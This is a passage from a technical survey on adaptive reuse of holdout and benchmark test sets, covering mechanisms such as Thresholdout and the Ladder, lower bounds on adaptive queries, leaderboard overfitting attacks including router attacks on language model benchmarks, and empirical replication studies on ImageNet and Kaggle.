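Hardt summarised the theory by saying that the number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout size. At these settings, the quadratic budget exceeds the linear one only above about 3.4 million examples, and with 10,000 examples it is less than one disagreement. The constant of 1,400 is mostly 8 × 13², where the 8 comes from composition and the 13 from the version of the transfer theorem available in 2015. The later theorem of Jung and colleagues replaces the 13 with a factor close to one, so much of the constant comes from the older proof. The formula also simplifies a logarithm, and without that simplification the budget for ten million examples is about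 39,000.

The accuracy theorem is even less useful at these settings. Bringing exp(−t/8) down to 5% requires t = 24, which makes the margin T + 1.25, wider than the full range of a quantity between 0 and 1. A better proof alone would not fix this, because the noise is too large. When τ is 0.05, the draw of η in step 4 averages 40 percentage points in size. τ is therefore better understood as a unit of noise than as the error of the answers. For a margin of T plus ten percentage points with 95% confidence, τ has to be 0.004. The larger of the two budgets is then 160 disagreements for ten million examples and none for 10,000.

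The conference version of the paper states the guarantee in a more practical form. There, Dwork and colleagues let τ stand for the total error, set T to 3τ/4 and use much less noise. With probability 1 − β, all of up to m answers are within τ of their population averages until the analyst has asked B queries whose training average is off by more than τ/2. The number of holdout examples this takes is of order

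(ln(m/β)/τ²) · √B,

leaving out a small logarithmic factor. The first term is what m questions fixed in advance would need, so adaptivity multiplies the cost by about √B. An analyst who seldom overfits can ask a number of questions that is exponential in n.

The first estimate can be any guess at the population average, because the proof does not require it to come from a training set. If only inflated scores matter, the mechanism can check for a gap in just that direction, and gaps in the other direction use no budget.

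### A test on noise variables

Dwork and colleagues tried the mechanism on an analyst who selects variables much as in Freedman's paradox. They generated 20,000 rows with 10,000 independent, normally distributed attributes, and labeled each row +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. The analyst uses half the rows for training and half as the holdout set, and picks the k attributes that correlate most strongly with the label, considering only those whose correlation has the same sign and exceeds a minimum size on both halves. In the final classifier, each chosen attribute votes according to the sign of its correlation.

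Over 100 runs with k = 500 and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's accuracy appeared to average more than 63% on both halves, with a standard deviation below half a point. No classifier could truly beat 50%. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of resampling data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result. When the analyst consulted the holdout set through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04 and τ = 0.01, the classifier no longer overfitted to it. In a second experiment, some attributes did correlate with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

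The theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, since its probability bound, 6·exp(−τ²n), is about 2.2, which is above one. With the Laplace noise in the algorithm, about a third of queries would also use up budget even if their training and holdout averages agreed perfectly. Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise in the experiment because it produces large draws less often. The result suggests that Thresholdout can work on much smaller samples than the proof requires, at least against an analyst who is careless but not trying to break it.

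### SparseValidate

Thresholdout works for averages and other quantities that no single example can change much. **SparseValidate**, from the same paper, accepts any yes-or-no test of the whole holdout set. For example, an analyst could ask whether choosing variables on the holdout set would produce a noticeably different list than choosing them on the training set. The analyst sees only the answer, and a yes means that validation failed. The mechanism stops after m tests or B failures, whichever comes first.

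The guarantee comes from counting, as with short answers. A record of m results with at most B failures can take only about m^B forms, so the analyst has at most that many possible next tests. If a test would raise a false alarm on fresh data with probability p, it raises one with probability at most m^B·p when the analyst chooses it based on the record. If p comes from Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of τ, the false alarm rate stays below exp(−τ²n) as long as B is at most τ²n/ln m. With 10,000 examples, a margin of five points and 1,000 tests, that allows three failures.

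### The Ladder

Few participants in a machine learning competition need an accurate score for every submission. What matters is the best result so far. Blum and Hardt therefore defined **leaderboard error** as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the lowest population error rate among the submissions up to then. (They work with error rates, so lower is better.)

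This is an easier target because the best score can only improve. If the leaderboard changes only when the error rate falls by at least λ, it can change at most about 1/λ times as the error rate goes from one to zero, however many submissions arrive. Every other submission gets the answer "no change", which reveals very little.

The **Ladder** keeps a current best value R, which starts at infinity. For each submission, it computes the error rate on the holdout set. If the error rate is below R − λ, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of λ, stores the result as the new R and displays it. Otherwise, it displays the old R again. With λ at one percentage point and R at 24%, a submission with an error rate of 23.4% gets 24%, and a submission with 22.6% gets 23%.

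To bound the error, Blum and Hardt count the possible histories, much as in SparseValidate. The moments when R changed and the values it took are enough to reconstruct everything the analyst saw. After k submissions this record takes at most (1/λ + 2)·log₂(4k/λ) bits. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over all possible records then give, for any a > 0,

P(leaderboard error > a + λ) ≤ exp(−2a²n + (1/λ + 2)·ln(4k/λ) + 1).

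A smaller step λ makes the displayed scores more precise but lets them change more times, so the sampling error grows like √(1/(λn)). The rounding and sampling errors are equal when λ is about n^(−1/3). Including logarithmic factors, the leaderboard error is then of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For 10,000 holdout examples and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of λ guarantees an error below about 16 points with 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak, because the coin-flip attack gains only ten points even when the scores are exact. The advantage appears with many more submissions. The guarantee is still about 19 points for a million submissions, whereas an attacker who sees exact scores could recover every label with about 10,000 submissions.

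The data requirement is high. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 0.01 requires a million examples, and notes that an organiser with that much data might do better giving it to participants for training. That estimate ignores constants and logarithms. With a million examples and 1,000 submissions, the inequality above guarantees only that the error is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

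A competition can run one Ladder for each team, but a participant with many accounts can get around it. The Ladder for a new account starts with a best loss of infinity, so the account's first submission always receives a score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a participant who opens a new account for each submission can carry out the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and comparing every submission with each rank in turn, which works regardless of who owns which account.

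### A version without a step size

A competition organiser may not know what step size λ to choose. Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version replaces λ with a statistical test. The test compares the errors of the new submission and the previous best on each holdout item and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. The score changes only if the error rate falls by more than s/√n, and the new score is reported to the nearest 1/n.

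The step therefore depends on how similar the two submissions are. If they differ in correctness on 4% of 10,000 items, s is about 0.2, and an improvement of 0.2 percentage points is enough. For two unrelated random labellings, s is about 0.7, and the improvement must be 0.7 percentage points. The rule corresponds to a paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call it mainly a heuristic, because the submissions depend on earlier scores and the rule doesn't correct for the number of tests.

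Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against the majority-vote attack with n = 4,000 public labels. The usual attack fails because most random labellings don't beat the best so far and so receive no new score. Among 1,000 random labellings, a new record occurs only about seven times on average, even if the slightest improvement counts. They therefore strengthened the attack by taking the vote only among labellings that had lowered the displayed score. The Ladder's score still stayed within the range that the best of k random labellings would reach by luck, which is a false gain of order √(log k/n). With exact scores, the false gain is of order √(k/n).

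They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 3,600 public test items. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences between those scores were not statistically significant. Kaggle's original leaderboard had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting comes from the attack.

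### Adding noise to the Ladder

The Ladder's answers contain no noise, and later attacks exploited this. Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, used a step-forward attack, which looks for features that each improve the score a little. The attack was able to overfit using the displayed scores, though considerably less when the Ladder required a more significant improvement. Their remedy, LadderBoot, displays the average score over b bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the holdout items with replacement. A smaller b makes the score noisier and the useful features harder to find.

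*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents an attack that reaches the Ladder's theoretical limit and a variant of the Ladder that does better. The attack requires a set of easy items whose labels the analyst knows. In the first submission, the analyst deliberately gets all the easy items wrong. In each later submission, the analyst guesses at random on the hard items and corrects enough easy ones to beat the previous score by the required step. The Ladder has to display a new score every time, and the analyst subtracts the known gain from the easy items to see how the guesses did. After about 1/λ scores, the analyst takes a majority vote on the hard items.

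The vote overfits by about √(1/(λn)), which is n^(−1/3) when λ is n^(−1/3). Hardt showed more generally that any leaderboard whose new scores are reliably within 1/(2√n) of the true sample average has a leaderboard error of at least about n^(−1/3). This limit applies to both of Blum and Hardt's versions, and the parameter-free one does even worse against the attack because it reveals more.

Hardt's variant, the **Shaky Ladder**, adds Laplace noise to the comparison and to each score it displays. A submission with sample error rate r changes the leaderboard if

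r + ξₜ < R − λ + ξ,

and the new R is then r + ξ′ₜ. The mechanism draws ξₜ and ξ′ₜ afresh for each submission, and draws a new ξ after each change. This is the sparse vector technique again, with the current best in the role of Thresholdout's training average, so submissions that change nothing cost no privacy.

There are at most about 4/λ changes. If each is private to degree ε, the composition rule makes the whole competition private to degree about ε/√λ, which also limits the sampling error. The noise is about 1/(εn), and λ must be about the same size for the comparison to work. Setting both ε/√λ and 1/(εn) equal to λ gives λ = n^(−0.4), which matches, up to logarithms, the bound on the leaderboard error that Hardt proved for the Shaky Ladder.

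No leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k/n), even when the participants fix all their submissions in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of one percentage point takes about a million examples with the Ladder, 100,000 with the Shaky Ladder and 10,000 at this limit. In Hardt's simulations, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or three percentage points for 10,000 examples, was enough to remove most of the majority attack's effect. This is less noise than the theorem requires, and Hardt conjectured that an error of order 1/√n might be achievable.

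Hardt also showed why proving this would be hard. An analyst can use any accurate leaderboard to answer ordinary statistical queries by adjusting an offset added to the query until the displayed score changes, which reveals the query's value. This lets a leaderboard with an error of α/2 answer about 1/(3α) queries to within α. A better rate than n^(−0.4) would therefore have improved the best bounds known in 2017 for adaptive queries in general.

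Those bounds have since improved. Gribelyuk and colleagues showed in 2026 that about √k/α + 1/α² examples are enough to answer k adaptive queries to within α. For up to about n queries, the error is of order 1/√n, again ignoring logarithms. A mechanism that scores every submission accurately also scores the best one accurately, so Hardt's conjectured rate is achievable for up to about n submissions. The Shaky Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of k, so its guarantee is better once there are more than about n^1.2 submissions, or about 63,000 for a test set of 10,000. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) builds on the Shaky Ladder's design to propose the Frontier Ladder, for benchmarks that score models on many criteria at once.

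## How many adaptive questions one test set can answer

By adding noise to averages, a mechanism that holds n independent examples can answer about n² adaptive queries within a fixed margin of error. Mechanisms that do better either answer an easier question, as the Ladder does, or rely on prior knowledge of the population, as Huh's does. No efficient mechanism can answer more than about n² arbitrary queries about an arbitrary population, where "efficient" means that running time grows at most polynomially with the number of examples, the length of each example and the length of the query.

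Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved the first limit of this kind, roughly n³ queries, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. A few months later, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*.

### Recovering the sample from the answers

Both proofs construct an analyst who defeats every efficient mechanism. In Steinke and Ullman's version, the population consists of 2,000n equally likely items, and the mechanism holds a sample of n of them. The analyst knows the population and works out from the mechanism's answers which items are in the sample.

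The method comes from digital watermarking. A company streaming a television series can give each subscriber a slightly different version of every episode. If some subscribers combine their copies and publish the result, each pirated episode contains only details from the pirates' own copies. After enough episodes, the company can identify the pirates and cancel their subscriptions. A **fingerprinting code** is a scheme for choosing the versions and tracing the pirates. In the attack, the items correspond to subscribers, the sample to the group of pirates, and each answer to a pirated episode.

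A simple scoring rule, which *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* uses against mechanisms that add noise, shows how the tracing works. For each query the analyst picks a random number p between 0 and 1, then gives each item x a value q(x), which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The population average is almost exactly p. When the answer a arrives, the analyst adds

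(a − p)·(q(x) − p)

to the score of every item x. For an item outside the sample, the answer doesn't depend on q(x), so the score stays near zero on average. An item in the sample makes up 1/n of the sample average and pulls the answer slightly toward its own value, so its score rises by an average of 1/(6n) per query.

Suppose the sample has 10,000 items and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to each average. A sample item's expected score grows in proportion to the number of queries, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. After about 16 million queries, the expected score is eight standard deviations above zero, enough to pick out nearly all the sample items from a population of 20 million. The analyst then asks what share of the population is on the recovered list. The true share is 0.05%, but the sample average is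 close to 100%. For a sample of n items and noise with standard deviation σ, the attack takes a number of queries proportional to (nσ)², which grows as n² when σ is fixed. If the mechanism returns exact averages, the attack takes about 770,000 queries.

A better mechanism could ignore its sample and average over the whole population, because the query specifies a value for every item. To prevent this, the analyst gives each item in the population a secret key and encrypts the item's value in each query with that key. The mechanism has only the keys in its sample, and an efficient mechanism can't break the encryption of the other values, so it has to answer from the sample. This step assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. That is the weakest assumption under which such encryption is possible.

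Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one example at a time, using about n² queries for each, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that removes each example as soon as the analyst has identified it, so about n² queries are enough for the whole sample. Their result still holds if the mechanism has to be accurate on only slightly more than half of the queries, and if an error of 0.99 counts as accurate for queries with values between −1 and 1.

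Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private". Differential privacy is achievable up to about n² queries on a sample of size n, and beyond that accurate answers reveal nearly the whole sample. Cohen and colleagues showed that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat a mechanism with b random bits after about n + b queries, so a mechanism needs about n² random bits to answer n² queries from such an analyst.

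### What unlimited computing power changes

The encryption stops only mechanisms with limited computing power. A mechanism without that limit can store one probability for every possible example as its internal model of the data. It corrects this model, as Huh's mechanism does, but needs no prior knowledge of the population. This method, called Private Multiplicative Weights, answers about 2^(n/√d) adaptive queries, where d is the number of bits that describe one example. Its running time is exponential in d, and with 100 yes-or-no attributes it already has to store about 10³⁰ probabilities.

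Even this way around the limit fails when the examples are long enough. Steinke and Ullman proved that no mechanism of any kind can answer more than about n² queries in the worst case if d is of order n². An example that long can hold a fresh secret bit for every query, and encryption that uses a fresh random bit for each message is unbreakable. Some real data sets have examples this long. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies, which often record millions of genome positions for each of a few hundred patients, while n² is only 90,000 for 300 patients.

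The limit also disappears when n is much larger than 2^d. The sample then contains nearly every possible example in nearly the right proportion, so its averages are accurate for any query.

### An analyst who does not know the population

In these proofs the analyst designs the population and knows all the secret keys. An analyst who knew that much would have no reason to query a mechanism about the population. In practice, a researcher who queries a test set usually knows no more about the population than the test set's owner does.

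Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) removed this advantage in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*. Their **balanced model** splits the adversary into a sampler, which chooses the population and supplies the sample, and an analyst, which asks the queries. The two cannot communicate. They proved that about n² queries still defeat every efficient mechanism.

Their attack instead uses identity-based encryption, in which anyone with a single public master key can encrypt a message to any recipient, but each recipient needs their own secret key to read it. Every example in the population contains its number, its secret key and the master key. The analyst first asks for the average of each bit of the master key. Because all examples contain the same master key, these averages are exactly 0 or 1, so any accurate mechanism reveals the key. The analyst can then encrypt a value for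 each item and run the earlier attack without knowing any secret key.

Nissim and colleagues proved that every balanced attack with the structure of the known ones requires public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than one-way functions. Their proof turns such an attack into a way for two people to agree on a secret over a line that others can listen to. One person plays the sampler and answers each query with the sample average, and the other plays the analyst. At the end, both can work out the population average of the last query. An eavesdropper can't, because otherwise a mechanism could use the same method to answer the last query correctly, and the attack would fail.

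No method can keep such a secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, so no balanced attack of this structure can defeat a mechanism with unlimited computing power. Researchers still don't know whether such a mechanism could answer exponentially many queries for every population, no matter how long the examples are.

The balanced model removes the objection about the analyst's knowledge, but its population is still artificial because it contains encryption keys, which photographs and exam questions do not. The n² result therefore limits what a mechanism can guarantee for every population and every analyst, and doesn't predict when a particular benchmark will fail. Nissim and colleagues take such results as guidance to look for mechanisms that work on well-behaved populations.

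### Correlated examples and known populations

The n² figure assumes that the examples are independent. When they are correlated, even a question fixed in advance can get a wrong answer, so researchers often restrict the analyst to **concentrated queries**, whose average on a fresh sample is very likely to be close to the population average. Exact sample averages are then enough for questions fixed in advance. However, *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* proves that a mechanism that adds independent noise to sample averages can answer only about n adaptive concentrated queries.

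In the hard case, a sample of 10,000 examples consists of 100 distinct items, each repeated 100 times. Each item has as much influence on an average as it would in a sample of 100, and the usual limit for a sample of 100 is about 100² = 10,000 queries. A benchmark with 100 questions about each of 100 documents could come close to the hard case if a model tends to get all the questions about a document right or all of them wrong. The proof covers only mechanisms that add noise, so other kinds might do better.

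Prior knowledge of the population has the opposite effect. Huh's mechanism is efficient but not bound by the n² limit, because it requires that no example be much more likely in the population than in a known distribution. The attacks violate this condition, since a known distribution could produce the secret keys only by chance. The condition holds for labelled data with known inputs, and also for records that an unknown filter selects from a known source, as long as the filter keeps at least a fixed share of them.

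### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it tracks only the best score so far, which can improve only a limited number of times. This assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Many language model benchmarks report a separate score for each task, and users may disagree about which tasks matter most. Youssef Allouah and John Duchi asked in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* how many examples a leaderboard needs to serve all of these users.

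In this setting, a benchmark measures d criteria, each as a loss between 0 and 1. A model's profile is its list of d population losses. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses a weighting, a list of d non-negative weights that add up to one. The leaderboard must report, within a fixed margin, the lowest weighted loss among all models submitted so far. Both the model and the weighting may depend on earlier reports.

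For k submissions, the leaderboard needs on the order of log k examples if the number of criteria, d, is fixed, and on the order of √k once d reaches a certain multiple of log k. Between the two, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it gives growth rates but not sample sizes. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. A mechanism that answers every adaptive query accurately also needs on the order of √k examples, so with enough criteria, tracking only the best score no longer reduces the number of examples needed.

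### Frontier capacity

The number of criteria determines how many submissions can become the best for some user. **Frontier capacity** is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all earlier ones by at least γ under some weighting that users may choose.

Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three profiles of losses on two criteria: (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Under equal weights, the second profile has a loss of 0.4, which is 0.1 better than the first. If only the second criterion counts, the third profile has a loss of 0.1, which is 0.3 better than the best earlier one. All three profiles therefore lead at some point by at least 0.1. If everyone used equal weights, the third profile would have a loss of 0.5 and wouldn't change the leaderboard.

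Under a fixed weighting, a sequence with a margin of 0.1 can contain at most 11 profiles, because the loss can fall by 0.1 only ten times. If users compare models on one criterion at a time, the maximum is 10d + 1. If they can use any weighting, the maximum grows exponentially with d. Allouah and Duchi prove this by placing profiles on a curved surface where each point is the best under its own weighting. The surface has room for exponentially many points that are far enough apart.

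High capacity lets an analyst use the leaderboard to answer arbitrary queries. Suppose the analyst wants the population average μ of some function with values between −1 and 1. The analyst takes the next profile b in a separated sequence, together with the weighting that favours it, and submits a model whose loss on each criterion is

(1 − 2ρ)·b + ρ·(1 + μ), with ρ = γ/4.

To do this, the analyst only has to build the function into the model's losses and doesn't need to know μ. The effect of μ is small compared with the margin, so the new model is certain to be the best under its weighting, and the leaderboard has to report its loss.

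For the third profile above, γ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.025. Under the weighting that counts only the second criterion, the model's loss is 0.095 + 0.025·(1 + μ), which is always between 0.095 and 0.145. The second model's loss is at least 0.38. If the leaderboard reports 0.125, then μ is 0.2. The next query can depend on this answer, so the number of adaptive queries the leaderboard answers is the smaller of k and the number of profiles in the sequence. Steinke and Ullman's result for mechanisms with unlimited computing power then implies that the number of examples must grow with the square root of the number of these queries.

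Publishing less information hardly helps. Even if the leaderboard gives only the name of the leading model, the analyst can submit two models with the same new profile, one that carries μ and another that carries a known threshold. The winner shows whether μ is above the threshold, and repeating this a few times with new thresholds narrows down μ. Allouah and Duchi proved that the √k factor remains.

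They also simulated the effect using 2,000 coin-flip examples and 4,096 submissions. With 36 criteria, each random predictor could rank first under its own weighting of them, and the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's mechanism, the **Frontier Ladder**, limits what the leaderboard reveals by keeping a short list of profiles and adding to it only when a submission is a clear improvement for some possible user. The list starts with the worst possible profile, a loss of 1 on every criterion. For each submission, the mechanism does the following:

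1. Compute the model's losses on the holdout set.
2. Find the weighting under which the model improves most on the list.
3. Compare this improvement with a threshold, using the sparse vector technique to add noise.
4. If the improvement is large enough, add noise to each loss and put the noisy profile on the list.
5. Report the lowest loss on the list under the weighting that the user asked for.

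Step 2 has to consider every weighting, including those nobody has requested yet. Suppose the list contains the profile (0, 1), a model with profile (1, 0) arrives, and the current user cares only about the first criterion. The new model is useless to this user but perfect for someone who cares only about the second criterion. If the mechanism discarded the new model, a later report could be wrong by as much as 1.

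Submissions that don't change the list use almost none of the privacy budget, and frontier capacity limits how many can change it. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the square root of the capacity and logarithmically with k. When the capacity exceeds k, a mechanism that adds noise to every answer needs fewer examples, about √k. The two mechanisms match the theorem's two regimes.

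For a fixed number of criteria d, the number of examples the guarantee requires grows as 1/ε^(d/2 + 2) as the margin ε shrinks. With one criterion this is 1/ε^2.5, the same as for the Shaky Ladder. With six criteria it is 1/ε⁵, so halving the margin takes 32 times as many examples.

### Random routers on language model benchmarks

To see whether the problem occurs at realistic sizes, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four benchmarks that score language models on five to ten tasks or categories. They used some of the questions to choose two good models with complementary mistakes. In each of 250 trials, they randomly split the remaining questions into a reused test set and a fresh set about twice as large, which stood in for the population.

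The attacker submits thousands of **routers**, each of which uses a random rule, fixed in advance, to choose which of the two models answers each question. The models don't need to be rerun to score a router, because the archive already contains both models' scores on each question. After seeing the feedback, the attacker keeps the routers that appeared to do well and submits a final router that sends each question to the model most of them chose. This is Blum and Hardt's majority vote, with a choice between two models in place of a random binary label.

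The trials compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard published a router's average loss only when that loss set a new record. With feedback on all criteria, it published the router's full profile unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. A trial produced a **false winner** if the last router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused part but not on the fresh part. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile across trials of the largest difference between the published best average loss and the best average loss on the fresh part.

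| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, all criteria | False winners, single score | Score gap, all criteria | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
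| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

The last router never ranked first on the fresh part. On HELM Lite, with feedback on all criteria, its average rank was 1.02 on the reused part and 4.06 on the fresh part.

The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, the leaderboard published the profiles of about 13,000 routers per trial when it gave feedback on all criteria, but a random router almost never set a record when it gave only a single score. The attacker needed the profiles of both underlying models, and the false-winner rates under feedback on all criteria equal the share of trials in which the leaderboard had published both. The attack therefore seems to have failed only when one of them was missing.

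When the leaderboard published every new record exactly, however small the improvement, even a single score produced false winners in almost half of the trials. Requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% under a single score, but only to 66.8% under feedback on all criteria. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they also kept real improvements off the leaderboard. The experiments added no noise to the scores, so they don't test the Frontier Ladder itself.

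The conditions favoured the attacker, because Allouah and Duchi chose pairs of models whose mistakes complemented each other, and the reused part of LiveBench had only 204 questions. They present the results as evidence of a vulnerability and leave open how often it affects ordinary model development. The replications that found little overfitting on older benchmarks don't settle this, because they mostly concern a single score. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided the development of later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh examples.

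## What happens to reused benchmarks in practice

In the router attacks, the attacker was trying to overfit. Finding out whether ordinary research also leads to overfitting requires comparing scores on a heavily used test set with scores on fresh examples from the same population. In 2019, two overlapping teams, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, made this comparison. One built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, and the other used test items that Kaggle had held back from participants.

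### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In ImageNet, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and in CIFAR-10 it sorts small images into ten. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on both test sets for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the larger image collection used for the original. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

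Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best ImageNet model and from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best CIFAR-10 model. Across all models, the drops were about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

drop = (score on the old test set − accuracy on the old population)
+ (accuracy on the old population − accuracy on the new population)
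+ (accuracy on the new population − score on the new test set).

The first part is the effect of reuse. The middle part arises if the new images come from a slightly different distribution, despite the team's efforts. The last part is the sampling error of the new test set, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images. One model's scores can't separate the first two parts, but comparing many models can help. Later models result from more tuning on the old test set, so if that tuning had inflated their scores, they should lose more on the new images than earlier models do.

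Models that were more accurate on the original test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the original images became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Small differences in how people select images can have a large effect. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers picked each image as an example of its class, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same candidate pool.

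| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares for the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy still varied by 14 points between them. They therefore consider a difference in distribution the most likely cause of the drops. But the shares don't fully explain the drops. The original images had an average share of 0.71 in the same tasks, so the matched set should have been no harder.

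The experiment also does not rule out that reuse inflated every model's score on the original test set by about the same number of points, which would not affect the ranking or the slope. Ruling this out would require images collected with the original test set and kept hidden for years.

*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports a similar result for text. SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Miller and co-workers rebuilt its test set after more than five years of heavy use and found no sign of overfitting from reuse. Accuracy fell sharply for all models on passages from other domains, but their ranking often stayed the same.

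### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle usually avoids a changed distribution by randomly splitting one set of test items into a public part and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to, and the private scores stay hidden until the competition ends. The private items therefore work as a fresh sample from the same population.

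*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and private test scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores matched closely in most contests. The top tenth of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public items, showed somewhat more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

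The few contests with large gaps usually had some other flaw. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the test data came from seven people, and the organisers put all of each person's recordings in either the public or the private part. Other contests had small test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private reviews. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the score on 100 items has a standard deviation of four points, so a large gap can appear without any reuse.

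One contest, on predicting how people vote, received 35,247 submissions scored on 696 public items. A single attacker who saw exact scores could have recovered every public label with about 700 submissions, but the contest isn't on the paper's list of outliers. The submissions came from many participants, none of whom saw all the scores.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Part of this result is expected, because the 95% margin of error on ImageNet's 50,000 test images would be only 1.3 points if researchers had picked the best of a million models fixed in advance. That calculation doesn't explain why adaptivity didn't make matters much worse. Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, since people build on models that set a new record and ignore most of the others.

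Another explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made their mistakes independently.

The union bound treats every model as though it could be lucky in its own way. Two similar models tend to be lucky on the same images, so the second one adds little risk. In the extreme case, a thousand copies of one model carry no more risk than a single copy. Suppose N representative models are enough for each of the k models to agree with a representative on at least a share η of the population. Mania and colleagues proved that the probability of any score being off by more than ε is then at most

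2N·exp(−nε²/2) + 2k·exp(−(nε/4)·ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

The first term counts only the representatives. The second counts all the models, but it shrinks quickly as η approaches 1.

This formula is too loose for ImageNet at a margin of one point, because the first term is already 0.16 with a single representative. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities numerically. For models with typical accuracy, the ordinary union bound shows with 95% confidence that up to about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, would all score within one point of their population accuracy. Accounting for the 85% similarity raises this number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model and the models' mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. The real models only partly fit these assumptions. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, but all 66 were wrong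 on 4.7%, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent.

Similarity between models also helps when analysts choose models adaptively. An analyst who sees k exact scores could ask an enormous number of different questions, depending on the answers. If a much smaller set of representative questions approximates all of them, the error bound can improve from the usual √(k/n) to √(√k/n), the same rate as with Gaussian noise. The evidence that this condition holds is indirect, because Mania and colleagues measured the similarity of models that people or search programs had built, whereas the theorem concerns every model that those people or programs might have built after seeing different scores.

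### Tasks with many classes

In the coin-flip attack, a score below 50% is as useful as one above it, because the analyst can reverse the guesses. With 1,000 classes, a wrong guess rules out only one class. Random guesses on 50,000 images are then right about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 7. With two classes the standard deviation is 112, so scores vary much more and give the analyst more information.

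Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, m. For k queries on a test set of n examples, the false gain is at most of order √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithms, when k is at most about n/m. Their efficient attack reached only √(k/(m²n)), and they posed closing this gap as an open problem. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya, 2019) closed it with attacks that reach the upper bound.

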